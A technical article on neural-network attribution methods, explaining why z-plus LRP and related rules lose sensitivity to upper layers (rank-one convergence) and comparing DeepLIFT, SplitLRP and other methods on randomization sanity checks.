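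Without biases, every column of a z-plus matrix sums to 1, so every column of the product does too. In a rank-one product all columns are multiples of $c$, so columns with the same sum must be identical. The heatmap is therefore the logit times a fixed pattern. It satisfies conservation exactly, but the layers above $k+1$ affect it only through the value of the logit. If random weights make the logit negative, the heatmap flips its sign. Sixt and colleagues saw such flips when they randomized the last layer, so they compared each new heatmap and its inverse with the original and kept the higher similarity.

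We can also read the z-plus portions as probabilities. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts LRP as a two-player game, describes the z-plus rule as an absorbing Markov chain, a random walk that ends when it reaches certain states. The walk starts at the explained logit and goes down one layer at a time, moving to each lower unit with a probability equal to its portion. A pixel's share of the logit is the probability that the walk ends there. Rank-one convergence means that this probability no longer depends on where the walk started. Rules with negative portions can't be read this way because, as Binder and colleagues remark, a matrix with negative entries is not a matrix of probabilities, even if its columns sum to 1.

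### The shrinking cone

Each column of $C_k$ is the heatmap that would result if one unit in layer $k+1$ held all the relevance. Under z-plus the columns have no negative entries, so no two of them are more than 90 degrees apart, and they span a cone. Multiplying $C_k$ by the next matrix produces new columns that are sums of the old ones with non-negative coefficients, so the new columns lie inside the old cone.

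To prove that the cone narrows to a single line, Sixt and colleagues track $s_k$, the cosine of the largest angle between two columns. Let $v_i$ be the old columns, scaled to length 1, and let $a$ and $b$ be the two columns of the next matrix that produce the widest new angle. Then

$$s_{k+1}\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_ib_j\,\langle v_i,v_j\rangle}{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)\left(\sum_j b_j\right)}\;\ge\;s_k .$$

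The first inequality follows from the triangle inequality, and the second holds because no cosine in the numerator is smaller than $s_k$. So $s_k$ never decreases, and because a cosine cannot exceed 1, it converges. Sixt and colleagues then suppose that the limit is below 1. Infinitely many of the later matrices would then multiply $s_k$ by a factor that exceeds 1 by at least a fixed amount, and $s_k$ would eventually pass 1, which is impossible. The limit must therefore be 1, unless the matrices approach one of a few forms that the theorem rules out.

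In the ring network, the largest angle between columns is 66 degrees after one layer, 43 after two, 26 after three and 0.6 after ten.

### The excluded cases

The theorem excludes limits in which a column is zero or two columns are orthogonal. A zero column has no direction, so its angle to the others is undefined. Under z-plus, a zero column would belong to a unit with no positive contributions, which is inactive unless it has a positive bias. An inactive hidden unit receives no relevance anyway, because the rule distributes relevance in proportion to activation.

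Orthogonal columns matter more in practice. Two nonnegative columns are orthogonal only if no row has a positive entry in both, so the two upper units must pass relevance to entirely different lower units. If a network consisted of two unconnected halves, relevance that started in one half would stay there, and the heatmap would always show which half it came from.

The last line of the proof excludes a further case that the theorem's statement omits, a column with only one non-zero entry. The omission matters for non-negative matrices in general. Multiplying the matrix

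$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

by itself again and again never brings its two columns closer than 45 degrees, although neither is zero and they are not orthogonal.

This gap does no harm to the argument about z-plus, because its columns sum to 1. For such matrices there is a more direct bound, long known from the theory of Markov chains. Take two columns of $Z$, pick the smaller of the two entries in each row, and add these up to get the overlap of the pair. Let $\omega$ be the smallest overlap of any pair. For two starting vectors $u$ and $v$ with the same total,

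$$\sum_i\big|(Zu)_i-(Zv)_i\big|\;\le\;(1-\omega)\sum_j|u_j-v_j| .$$

Any layer in which every pair of columns overlaps therefore brings two relevance vectors closer together. In the ring network the overlap is 1/3, so each layer shrinks the difference to at most 2/3 of its size.

The bound also avoids the theorem's premise of an infinite sequence of matrices that converge to a limit. VGG-16 has only 16 layers of weights, all different. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that after finitely many layers, the upper ones may still be able to change the heatmap's direction, and they claim only that this influence decreases with depth. To measure how fast it decreases, they simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating each convolution as if it covered a single position. Chains of non-negative matrices with half their entries set to zero converged exponentially, and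 after seven multiplications the columns agreed to within rounding error.

### Why convolutions converge more slowly

In a dense (fully connected) layer, every upper unit receives input from every lower unit. With hundreds of inputs, any two upper units almost certainly have positive weights on some of the same inputs, so their columns overlap. Sixt and colleagues conclude that dense layers meet the theorem's conditions.

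A convolutional unit receives input only from a small patch of the layer below, so two units at distant positions have no inputs in common and their columns are orthogonal. With 1×1 kernels, positions never mix, and convergence happens separately at each one. The balance between channels at each position approaches a fixed pattern, but the upper layers can still determine how much relevance each position receives.

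Neighbouring 3×3 kernels overlap, so the region that one upper unit can reach grows by one position in every direction with each layer. On a 7×7 grid, units in opposite corners can reach the same lower position after three layers. On a 224×224 grid, this would take 112 layers if pooling did not shrink the grid. Convolutions therefore converge more slowly across the whole image than dense layers do. Sixt and colleagues still found considerable global convergence in ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, whose last group of convolutions works on a 7×7 grid.

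### Ten layers of the ring network

The ring network has no distant positions, so its convergence is easy to follow. The explanations of classes 1 and 2 start from the relevance vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which differ by (1, −1, 0). After one z-plus layer the difference is (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), and after two it is (0.33, 0, −0.33). The length of the difference falls from 1.41 to 0.82 and then to 0.47.

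The length shrinks by the same factor at every layer. If a unit on the ring passes the portions $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ to its three inputs, each layer multiplies the length of any difference between two vectors with equal totals by

$$\sqrt{p_0^2+p_1^2+p_2^2-p_0p_1-p_1p_2-p_2p_0}.$$

Under z-plus, each layer multiplies the length of the difference by $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58, so ten layers reduce it to $1/243$ of its original length. Under LRP-0, whose portions are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, the factor is $\sqrt{1.75}$, or about 1.32, and after ten layers the difference is about 16 times its original length.

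| Rule | Factor per layer | Factor over ten layers | Heatmap for class 1 after ten layers | Cosine similarity with class 2 heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-plus | 0.58 | 0.004 | (0.335, 0.331, 0.335) | 0.99995 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=1$ | 0.87 | 0.25 | (0.50, 0.26, 0.23) | 0.83 |
| LRP-0 | 1.32 | 16.4 | (7.52, 3.88, −10.41) | −0.50 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 2.08 | 1,528 | (195, 769, −963) | −0.50 |

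All four heatmaps sum to 1, up to rounding. The two z-plus heatmaps would look identical on a screen, while the LRP-0 heatmaps for the two classes are clearly different. The gamma rule with $\gamma=1$ also loses the difference, but more slowly than z-plus, because it still passes down some negative relevance.

By the same arithmetic, if a cascade has replaced only the top layer's weights, z-plus gives every input between 32.9% and 33.7% of the logit, because the nine layers below are unchanged. This holds for any new weights that leave the logit with at least one positive contribution. With five unchanged layers the range is 29.6% to 37.0%, and with only one it is 0 to 67%. The heatmap therefore becomes sensitive to the weights only when the randomization gets close to the input.

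### Rules with negative portions

Under alpha-beta with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, differences in the ring network roughly double at every layer, reaching about 1,500 times their original length after ten layers. The theorem doesn't cover this rule because the rule's matrices contain negative entries. Sixt and colleagues found empirically that the rule converges in trained networks, but the ring network shows that it doesn't always converge.

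A rough estimate suggests that the width of the layers makes the difference. Take layers of $n$ units each, and assume that all contributions have the same size and random signs. About half the entries in a column of the alpha-beta matrix are then $2\alpha/n$, and the other half are $-2\beta/n$. They average $1/n$ and scatter around this average by $(\alpha+\beta)/n$. When we subtract two relevance vectors with equal totals, the average part cancels and only the scatter remains. Each layer multiplies the length of the difference by about

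$$\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 512 units per layer, the estimated factor is 0.04 for z-plus, 0.13 for $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and 0.40 for $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$. All three settings would converge in layers this wide, though at very different speeds. With three units per layer, the estimated factor for $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ is 1.73, so differences grow, as they do on the ring.

LRP-0 differs in this estimate because it divides by the signed sum of the contributions. The contributions partly cancel, so their sum is typically only about $\sqrt n$ times as large as a single contribution, and the portions are about $1/\sqrt n$ in size rather than $1/n$. The factor is then close to 1 regardless of the layer's width. Trained weights are not random, so these figures may not hold for a particular network.

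Sixt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They multiplied chains of random matrices, varying the weight of the negative entries, and the chains still converged for $\beta$ below about 4. They therefore added the unusual setting $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$ to their experiments.

Their study also contains a method that tends towards rank one without being positive-only. PatternNet replaces each unit's weights $w$ in the backward pass with an estimate of the signal the unit responds to, calculated as

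$$a=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[h]\,w}{w^T\mathrm{cov}[h]\,w},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}[h]$ is the covariance matrix of the unit's inputs. Multiplying a vector by a covariance matrix turns it towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, so all the columns lean the same way. In almost all the VGG-16 pattern matrices, the largest singular value was more than six times the second largest, a sign that one direction dominates. Dropping negative contributions is therefore sufficient for convergence under the theorem's conditions, but not necessary.

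### Measuring convergence in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues ran their experiments on three networks. The smallest had four convolutional and two dense layers and classified small photographs from CIFAR-10. The other two were VGG-16, which ends in several dense layers, and ResNet-50, which has one dense layer and skip connections that carry activations past groups of layers. The researchers used 200 validation images.

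To measure convergence directly, they introduced cosine similarity convergence (CSC). The method leaves the network's weights alone and replaces the relevance instead. At a chosen upper layer, they discard the actual relevances and insert a vector $v_1$ of random numbers from a normal distribution. They propagate it down with the rule under test, repeat this with a second random vector $v_2$, and compare the results at each lower layer $l$:

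$$\mathrm{CSC}_l=\frac{r_l(v_1)\cdot r_l(v_2)}{\lVert r_l(v_1)\rVert\,\lVert r_l(v_2)\rVert},$$

where $r_l(v)$ is the relevance at layer $l$ when the pass starts from $v$. Two random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly orthogonal, so the cosine starts near 0. If the chain has rank one, both results are multiples of the same vector and the cosine is 1, or −1 if the multiples have opposite signs. Sixt and colleagues drew five random vectors per image, which gave 1,000 paths in total, and reported the median.

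Computing the whole product matrix and comparing its two largest singular values would be a more direct check, but the matrix is impractically large. The random vectors are a reasonable substitute and, if anything, a demanding test for z-plus. Actual z-plus relevance has the same sign everywhere, so the vectors for two classes are at most 90 degrees apart (ignoring sign) before the pass begins.

| Rule | Does the theorem cover it? | CSC in the trained networks |
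|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | No | No convergence |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ (z-plus) | Yes, under its conditions | Among the fastest; median above 0.999999 on the CIFAR-10 network |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | No | At least 0.99 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$ | No | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |

A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, and 0.999999 to less than a tenth of a degree. The z-plus figure comes from a network with only six layers of weights, which is evidence that the problem isn't limited to very deep networks.

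The evidence for $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$ is less clear. Sixt and colleagues write in their introduction that alpha-beta does not converge when the two parameters are large enough, but in their results they report that this setting still converges on VGG-16, though more weakly. They also report that it produces noisier heatmaps. So increasing $\beta$ restores some influence of the upper layers, but also brings back the noise that the positive rules were meant to remove.

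For convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues calculate the cosine in CSC separately at each position of the feature map, across the channels. A value near 1 means that the balance between channels has become fixed at that position, but the upper layers may still move relevance from one part of the image to another. This limitation matters most for composite rules that use LRP-0 in the dense layers.

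The cascading randomization test compares whole heatmaps. Sixt and colleagues ran it on VGG-16 and measured the similarity with SSIM. The converging methods' heatmaps kept an SSIM close to 1 even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers, while the other methods' heatmaps changed. The same split appeared on ResNet-50, and again when the methods explained a random logit instead of the correct one. DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method that passed, and a version without the exchange between positive and negative relevance converged like z-plus.

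Even when the heatmap hardly changes, the route that relevance takes through the network may change a great deal. *Playing the Network Backward* compares distributions of whole paths from the logit to the pixels. Under cascading randomization, the distance between these distributions distinguishes the trained network from the randomized one even where their heatmaps look alike. This is unsurprising, since every path runs through the randomized layers. It is also compatible with the rank-one account, in which the upper part of the path changes but its end point doesn't. A user who sees only the heatmap can't make use of this difference.

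### SplitLRP

A recent method provides a useful test of the theory, because it takes a rule that normally responds to the upper layers and applies it to a network without negative weights. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained ReLU network $f$ into two streams $g$ and $h$ with $f=g-h$. They separate each weight matrix into $W=W^+-W^-$, where neither part has negative entries, and calculate

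$$z^+=W^+a^++W^-a^-,\qquad z^-=W^-a^++W^+a^-,$$

$$a^+_{\text{new}}=\max(z^+,z^-),\qquad a^-_{\text{new}}=z^- .$$

The difference $a^+_{\text{new}}-a^-_{\text{new}}$ always equals the original unit's activation. For the example unit with weights 1, 0.5 and −0.5, we can write each input of 1 as $1-0$. Then $z^+$ is 1.5 and $z^-$ is 0.5, so the new activations are 1.5 and 0.5, and their difference is 1, as before.

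The attribution method SplitLRP applies the epsilon rule to these streams, with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. On the original network, this rule would be almost the same as gradient times input. The split network has no negative contributions to cancel the positive ones, so the epsilon rule gives practically the same portions as z-plus. The positive stream of the example unit passes 0.67, 0.33 and 0 to its inputs. If the rank-one account is right, SplitLRP should lose the influence of the upper layers even though the split network computes the same function as the original.

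Zimmermann and Loho tested this on VGG-16 by resetting its last three layers to Gaussian noise and comparing the heatmaps before and after on 566 ImageNet images. The Deconvolution method in the table is related to Guided Backpropagation and also discards negative values during the backward pass.

| Method | Histogram-of-gradients similarity | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four settings | 0.994–0.998 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.446–0.562 |
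| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |

On the first two scores, the SplitLRP heatmaps are almost unchanged, and the order of the pixels by relevance stays nearly the same even though the layers above have lost their learned weights. SSIM, however, is lower for SplitLRP than for gradient times input. A change of scale could explain this, since the upper layers in a rank-one chain can change only the scale of the relevances. The first two scores ignore scale, whereas SSIM compares brightness and contrast. The published scores don't show whether this is the reason.

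Zimmermann and Loho instead attribute the result to exploding gradients in a network with only non-negative weights, which leave the last layers with too little effect on the propagated relevance. The two explanations are similar, since both depend on the absence of cancellation. Two other methods from the same paper, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, work on the same streams but subtract a multiple of the product of the absolute weight matrices during the backward pass. Their rank correlations after the reset were between 0.10 and 0.73. This return of sensitivity is consistent with the rank-one account, since the subtraction removes much of what the backward signals have in common.

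SplitLRP also shows that an insensitive method can do well on other tests. In its best setting, the pixel with the highest relevance fell inside the labelled object in 87% of the images, compared with 68% for the gamma rule with $\gamma=0.25$.

### Rival explanations

Before the rank-one theorem, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, offered another reason why LRP heatmaps barely depend on what they are supposed to explain. They used z-plus in all layers but the first on three ImageNet networks and got nearly the same heatmap for every class. They attributed this to the ReLU masks (the record of which units are active) and the pooling switches (the record of which unit won at each max-pooling step). Relevance can flow only through active units and winning positions, and these are the same for every class, so the same pixels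 can receive relevance whichever logit the pass starts from.

Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, but they describe it as blaming "missing" masks, whereas Gu and colleagues blamed masks that are present and shared. Masks cannot be the main cause, because gradient times input uses the same masks and switches, yet randomizing the top layers already changes its signed scores. In the ring network with the input (1, 1, 1), every unit is active and there is no pooling, so the masks exclude nothing, but z-plus still loses the difference between the classes. Gu and colleagues also acknowledged that the masks fix only where relevance can be non-zero, and that the values may differ slightly from class to class. The shrinking cone explains why these differences are only slight, which their account does not. Masks do help explain why heatmaps from different methods share the same blank areas.

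In the same year, Nie, Zhang and Patel had offered another explanation for methods that apply a ReLU to the backward signal. They argued in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution partly reconstruct the input image, and that this reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decision. They identified the backward ReLU and the local connections of convolutional networks as the two main causes. The rank-one theorem doesn't apply to these methods because the ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear, so it is no longer a fixed chain of matrices. Sixt and colleagues accept that these methods fail in a different way and that their own results agree with the earlier analysis.

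In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) criticise the rank-one theory as too narrow and propose a single explanation for LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, Guided Backpropagation and a related method called RectGrad. They argue that filtering out negative values aligns the heatmap with the input, and they prove that this happens in a network with one hidden layer even when the weights are random.

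The z-plus formula shows how this can come about. For a network with one hidden layer, the relevance of input $i$ is

$$R_i=x_i\sum_j\frac{w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w_{i'j}^+}\,R_j .$$

Under a positive-only rule, all terms of the sum over $j$ have the same sign. If the weights are random and relevance is spread over many hidden units, the sum is nearly the same for every input, and the heatmap is roughly the image multiplied by a constant. Under LRP-0, the terms have both signs and largely cancel, so the sum differs from input to input and changes with each new draw of the weights.

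Rank-one convergence explains why the upper layers lose their influence as relevance passes through more layers, but not what the remaining pattern looks like. Alignment explains why the pattern resembles the image, even in a shallow network. Both theories can be true of z-plus, since the fixed pattern $c$ in a network with random lower layers may be close to the input.

The two accounts differ more on what should happen near the end of a cascade. In the rank-one account, $c$ depends on the weights of the lower layers, so randomizing those weights should be able to change the heatmap. If alignment were the whole explanation, the heatmap would still resemble the image with no trained weights left. Experiments that randomize only the upper layers cannot distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same result. For how the upper layers lose their influence, the CSC measurements favour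 the rank-one account, because they show two unrelated relevance vectors converging in a network with unchanged weights.

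## Why DeepLIFT keeps the influence of later layers

DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method to pass the randomization test in the study by Sixt and colleagues, who counted LRP-0 as a gradient method. They attribute the result to DeepLIFT's rule for linear layers, which lets positive and negative contributions mix during the backward pass. A simpler explanation is that DeepLIFT with its most common rule, Rescale, is nearly the gradient times the input. The two explanations are equivalent for Rescale, but only the first applies to RevealCancel. Neither guarantees that DeepLIFT passes on every network.

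### Two streams that mix

DeepLIFT can give each unit two multipliers, $m_j^+$ for the part of the difference from the reference that raises the unit's weighted sum and $m_j^-$ for the part that lowers it. Suppose a lower unit $i$ is above its reference activation. It raises the upper units it reaches through positive weights and lowers those it reaches through negative weights, so its own multiplier draws on both streams:

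$$m_i=\sum_j\left(w_{ij}^+\,m_j^+ + w_{ij}^-\,m_j^-\right).$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if positive and $w^-$ is the weight if negative; each is zero otherwise. For a unit below its reference, $w^+$ and $w^-$ swap places. Sixt and colleagues identify this formula as the reason DeepLIFT doesn't converge.

To test the idea, they built a version of DeepLIFT that uses only positive weights in the positive stream and only negative weights in the negative stream. The positive stream is then a chain of non-negative matrices, as under z-plus. The negative stream behaves similarly, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. The theory therefore predicts that both streams converge.

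In the ring network, 59,049 paths lead from one logit through ten layers of weights to the inputs. The altered version keeps only the 1,024 paths with all positive weights and the one with all negative weights. For the input (1, 1, 1) and a zero reference, its positive stream is exactly the z-plus heatmap multiplied by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so it loses the difference between the classes just as z-plus does.

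In the trained networks, the altered version converged as predicted, except in ResNet-50. Its CSC, the cosine similarity between two random relevance vectors after the backward pass, reached at least 0.99, and it was among the fastest methods to converge, along with z-plus and PatternNet. DeepLIFT did not converge. In ResNet-50, the altered version's CSC was 0 in the first layers, which Sixt and colleagues attribute to numerical instability rather than a return of sensitivity. They don't say what caused the instability, but the altered rule has no normalisation, so its values can grow or shrink by a large factor at every layer and may have left the range that the software can represent.

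The experiment shows that mixing is necessary but not sufficient for DeepLIFT's result. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ also passes negative relevance from layer to layer, yet it still converged. This is probably because the rule normalises positive and negative contributions separately, which favours convergence in wide layers. DeepLIFT instead passes the weights down at their original size, and their positive and negative values largely cancel.

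### The gradient explanation

Rescale gives both parts the same multiplier, so the formula above reduces to $\sum_j w_{ij}m_j$, which is an ordinary backward pass through the signed weights. In a ReLU network with a zero reference and no biases, the result is the gradient times the input, as *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) notes.

VGG-16 and ResNet-50 have biases, so the equivalence isn't exact for them. What carries over is the form of the backward pass. Let the diagonal matrix $D_l$ hold the ratios $\Delta y/\Delta z$ of the units that the weights $W_l$ feed, and let $m$ hold the multipliers that arrive at layer $k+1$ from above. The Rescale heatmap is

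$$C=(x-x^0)\odot\left(W_1D_1W_2D_2\cdots W_kD_k\,m\right).$$

None of the ratios in $D_l$ is negative, so Rescale leaves every negative weight in place whatever the reference and the biases.

| Version of DeepLIFT | Equal to gradient times input? | What multiplies the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale, zero reference, no biases | Yes | 0 or 1 |
| Rescale, other references or biases | Not in general | One number from 0 to 1 per unit |
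| RevealCancel | No | Separate numbers for positive and negative weights |

Rescale may still converge on some networks, so DeepLIFT's sensitivity to later layers depends on the network as well as the rule. If all of a network's weights are positive, the gradient is itself a product of non-negative matrices, and the rank-one theorem can apply to it. SplitLRP loses the influence of later layers in the same way.

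Sixt and colleagues don't report which DeepLIFT rule or reference they used. They mention both Rescale and RevealCancel, and give zeros and a blurred image as example references. They used the deeplift package, which supports both rules, added support for ResNet's skip connections, and thanked Avanti Shrikumar for help with the implementation. How much we can learn from their result depends on the missing details. If they used Rescale with a zero reference, DeepLIFT's pass largely repeats that of LRP-0. If they used RevealCancel, the result would be evidence about a rule that treats positive and negative contributions differently.

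### A reference that imitates z-plus

On the single example unit, Rescale with the reference (0, 0, 1) gave the same shares as z-plus, including zero for the third input. Rescale remains sensitive to the weights even with such a reference, because the third share becomes zero only in the final multiplication by $x-x^0$. The multiplier of the third input still contains the weight of −0.5, and in a deeper network Rescale passes the multipliers down to earlier layers.

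In the ten-layer ring network with the input (1, 1, 1) and this reference, the Rescale heatmap is (3.17, −1.50, 0) for class 1 and (−7.64, 7.37, 0) for class 2. In a rank-one chain, the ratio of the first two scores would be the same for both classes, but here it is about −2.1 for class 1 and −1.0 for class 2. The z-plus heatmaps of the two classes were practically identical at this depth.

The choice of reference still affects the attributions considerably, including whether the third input counts against class 1 in the two-layer network. But the heatmap changes with the upper layer's weights under either reference, so the randomization test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

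### RevealCancel as a mild gamma rule

RevealCancel gives positive contributions more weight than negative ones, which makes it a harder case. For an active unit with no bias and a zero reference, its formulas simplify. The positive part gets the multiplier

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{z_j}{\Delta z_j^+}\right)$$

and the negative part gets $\tfrac12$. These are exactly the portions of the gamma rule with $\gamma=z_j/\Delta z_j^+$, a value that differs from unit to unit and lies between 0 and 1. For the example unit it is 1 divided by 1.5, or 0.67.

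The rule therefore shares some of gamma's tendency to converge. In the ring network, each hidden layer shrinks the difference between two classes to about 95% of its length. After ten layers of weights, the heatmaps for classes 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.15, compared with −0.50 for LRP-0 and 0.83 for gamma with $\gamma=1$. In a much deeper ring, the two heatmaps would be almost identical, even though the two streams mix at every layer.

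Wide layers should be less affected. If a unit's positive contributions add up to 10 and its negative ones to −9, then $\gamma$ is only 0.1 and RevealCancel is close to LRP-0. RevealCancel also passes signals through inactive units, which the gradient blocks. If the contributions are 9 and −10, the ReLU outputs zero and Rescale's multiplier is 0, while RevealCancel's multipliers are 0.5 and 0.45. Both effects suggest that RevealCancel would also pass the test on a trained network of ordinary depth, but this is inferred from the formula, not measured.

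### The outline in the difference from the reference

In DeepLIFT, the factor $x-x^0$ can keep an outline visible after the model is randomized, as the image itself does in gradient times input. If the reference is a blurred copy of the image, $x-x^0$ is large mainly at edges and fine texture, like the output of an edge detector, so this choice could produce the kind of misleading picture that Adebayo and colleagues warned about.

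Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the effect of this factor by running the cascading test on an Inception network, with ten random draws per layer, and comparing Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplication by $x-x^0$. Without it, the heatmaps looked random from the third randomized stage onwards, and their structural similarity to the original was almost half that of the full version. Randomizing the last layer was enough to reduce the signed rank correlation to about zero for both versions. They also showed DeepLIFT heatmaps without the factor, which changed visibly when the weights changed.

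This fits Zimmermann and Loho's test on VGG-16, in which DeepLIFT's SSIM stayed much higher than its signed rank correlation.

The problem is smaller for data that have no outline. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the cascade on a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. BERT represents each token as a long vector, so they summed the scores within each vector to get one score per token. The median cosine similarity with the original scores was close to zero, with or without the multiplier. They suggest that the multiplier's effects largely cancel in the sum.

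A network usually receives each position in a DNA sequence as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is present and zeros for the other three. If the reference is another sequence, every position where the two share a letter scores zero, whatever the weights. For two unrelated sequences in which all four letters are equally common, that is about a quarter of positions. *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*, from the genomics toolkit tangermeme, calls the choice of reference sequence critical. DeepLIFT SHAP reduces the dependence on any one reference by averaging DeepLIFT scores over many, so a position rarely scores zero against all of them.

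### Tests on brain recordings

Neuroscientists have tested DeepLIFT on brain data, with conflicting results. In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) trained networks on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans to predict what a person was doing or feeling, such as moving a hand, looking at faces or being in pain. The networks had three or four convolutional layers and one dense layer. They trained ten networks on each of three datasets, which had 44, 44 and 58 people, and average test accuracies ranged from 78% to 96%.

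For the randomization test, Thomas and colleagues compared the heatmaps of the trained networks with those of a network whose weights were all random. DeepLIFT heatmaps differed less between the trained and random networks than those of the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM and DeepLIFT SHAP, which used 50 random samples from the data as references. Their summary lists DeepLIFT, gradient times input and a composite of LRP-0 and gamma as not comparably sensitive to the model. They computed the DeepLIFT scores with the software library Captum, which implements the Rescale rule.

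This is weaker evidence against DeepLIFT than it looks:

- DeepLIFT served as the baseline for the statistical comparison. The result means that some methods changed more than DeepLIFT, not that DeepLIFT failed to change.
- Randomizing every layer at once doesn't isolate the upper ones. Guided Backpropagation did well here, although its heatmap on VGG-16 stays the same when only the last layer is random.
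- They measured similarity by mutual information, which is how much one heatmap reveals about the other. It ignores signs, so a heatmap and its negative count as fully similar, and two heatmaps that share the factor $x-x^0$ can score high even if their signs are unrelated.

The last point may also explain why DeepLIFT SHAP did better, though the study didn't test this. DeepLIFT SHAP multiplies by 50 different values of $x-x^0$ and averages the results.

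Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG using simulated ground truth*, reached the opposite result with simulated recordings of electrical brain activity. Because they generated the signals themselves, they knew which moments, frequencies or scalp positions distinguished the classes. They compared twelve methods at five noise levels. The networks classified at least 98% of the signals correctly in all three tasks at the lowest noise level, and between 42% and 74% at the highest.

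Randomizing the weights produced DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient times input heatmaps with low similarity to the originals in all three tasks, by both correlation and SSIM. The plain gradient, which Thomas and colleagues had found sensitive, did poorly. Correlation takes signs into account, unlike mutual information, so the choice of measure probably explains part of the disagreement, as it did in the dispute over Integrated Gradients.

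The simulation also shows that passing the randomization test is weak evidence of accuracy. DeepLIFT located the relevant moments and frequencies most accurately, but GradCAM and a related method, ScoreCAM, better matched the true pattern of scalp positions. ScoreCAM did so despite failing the test, which DeepLIFT passed. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal found that ScoreCAM's heatmaps in this task hardly changed when they randomized the weights.

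## Heatmaps that are the same for every class, and attempts to repair them

Sixt and colleagues computed z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on the same photograph, using VGG-16. After they scaled both heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, the total difference across all 50,176 pixels was 0.000371, which averages to less than a hundred-millionth of the full range per pixel.

One photograph might not be representative, so they also compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen class on 200 validation images. For the methods that converge to rank one, the structural similarity (SSIM) of the two heatmaps was very close to 1. For the others it was between 0.4 and 0.8. Even a good method should score above 0, because both heatmaps depend on the same image and the same lower layers. But a score near 1 is hard to justify, because a random ImageNet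 class usually has nothing to do with the picture.

### Why single-object images hid the problem

On an image with a single object, a heatmap that highlights whatever is in the picture looks right even if it is the same for every class. The usual localisation tests can't detect this problem either, because they only measure how much relevance falls inside the box around the labelled object.

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, ran such a test on two datasets. ImageNet labels one class per image, while many Pascal VOC images contain several. Their score is

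$$\mu_w=\frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}\cdot\frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}},$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the positive relevance inside the box, $R_{\text{tot}}$ is the positive relevance in the whole image, and $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the two areas in pixels. A heatmap with equal relevance everywhere scores 1. On ImageNet, z-plus scored 1.61 and LRP-0 scored 1.35. On Pascal VOC the order reversed, with 1.49 for z-plus and 2.13 for LRP-0.

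Class-insensitivity is probably only part of the reason. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the poor LRP-0 score on ImageNet to the greater depth of the network used there, VGG-16, compared with the CaffeNet used on Pascal VOC. But they attribute the weak z-plus result on Pascal VOC to the rule's tendency to mark every object in the image.

A more direct test is to explain a class other than the most probable one. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, computed z-plus heatmaps for the second most probable class on VGG-16 and masked a small patch around the most relevant pixel. This made that class more probable, as did masking a random patch. They infer that the pixel lay on the main object, which belonged to a different class.

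### Subtracting a second heatmap

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, had already run into the problem. Their method, Excitation Backprop, is the z-plus rule read as probabilities, and on a photograph of a zebra and an elephant its heatmap for "elephant" also marked the zebra. Their remedy gives each class a dual unit with the same weights but opposite signs, in this case a "non-elephant" unit, and subtracts the dual unit's heatmap. Because the backward pass is linear, the subtraction can take place in the top layer:

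$$R=\max\big(0,\;Z_1\cdots Z_{n-1}(Z_n-N_n)\,e_k\big).$$

Here $e_k$ selects class $k$, $Z_n$ is the top layer's z-plus matrix and $N_n$ is the z-plus matrix for the negated weights. All the layers below still use z-plus.

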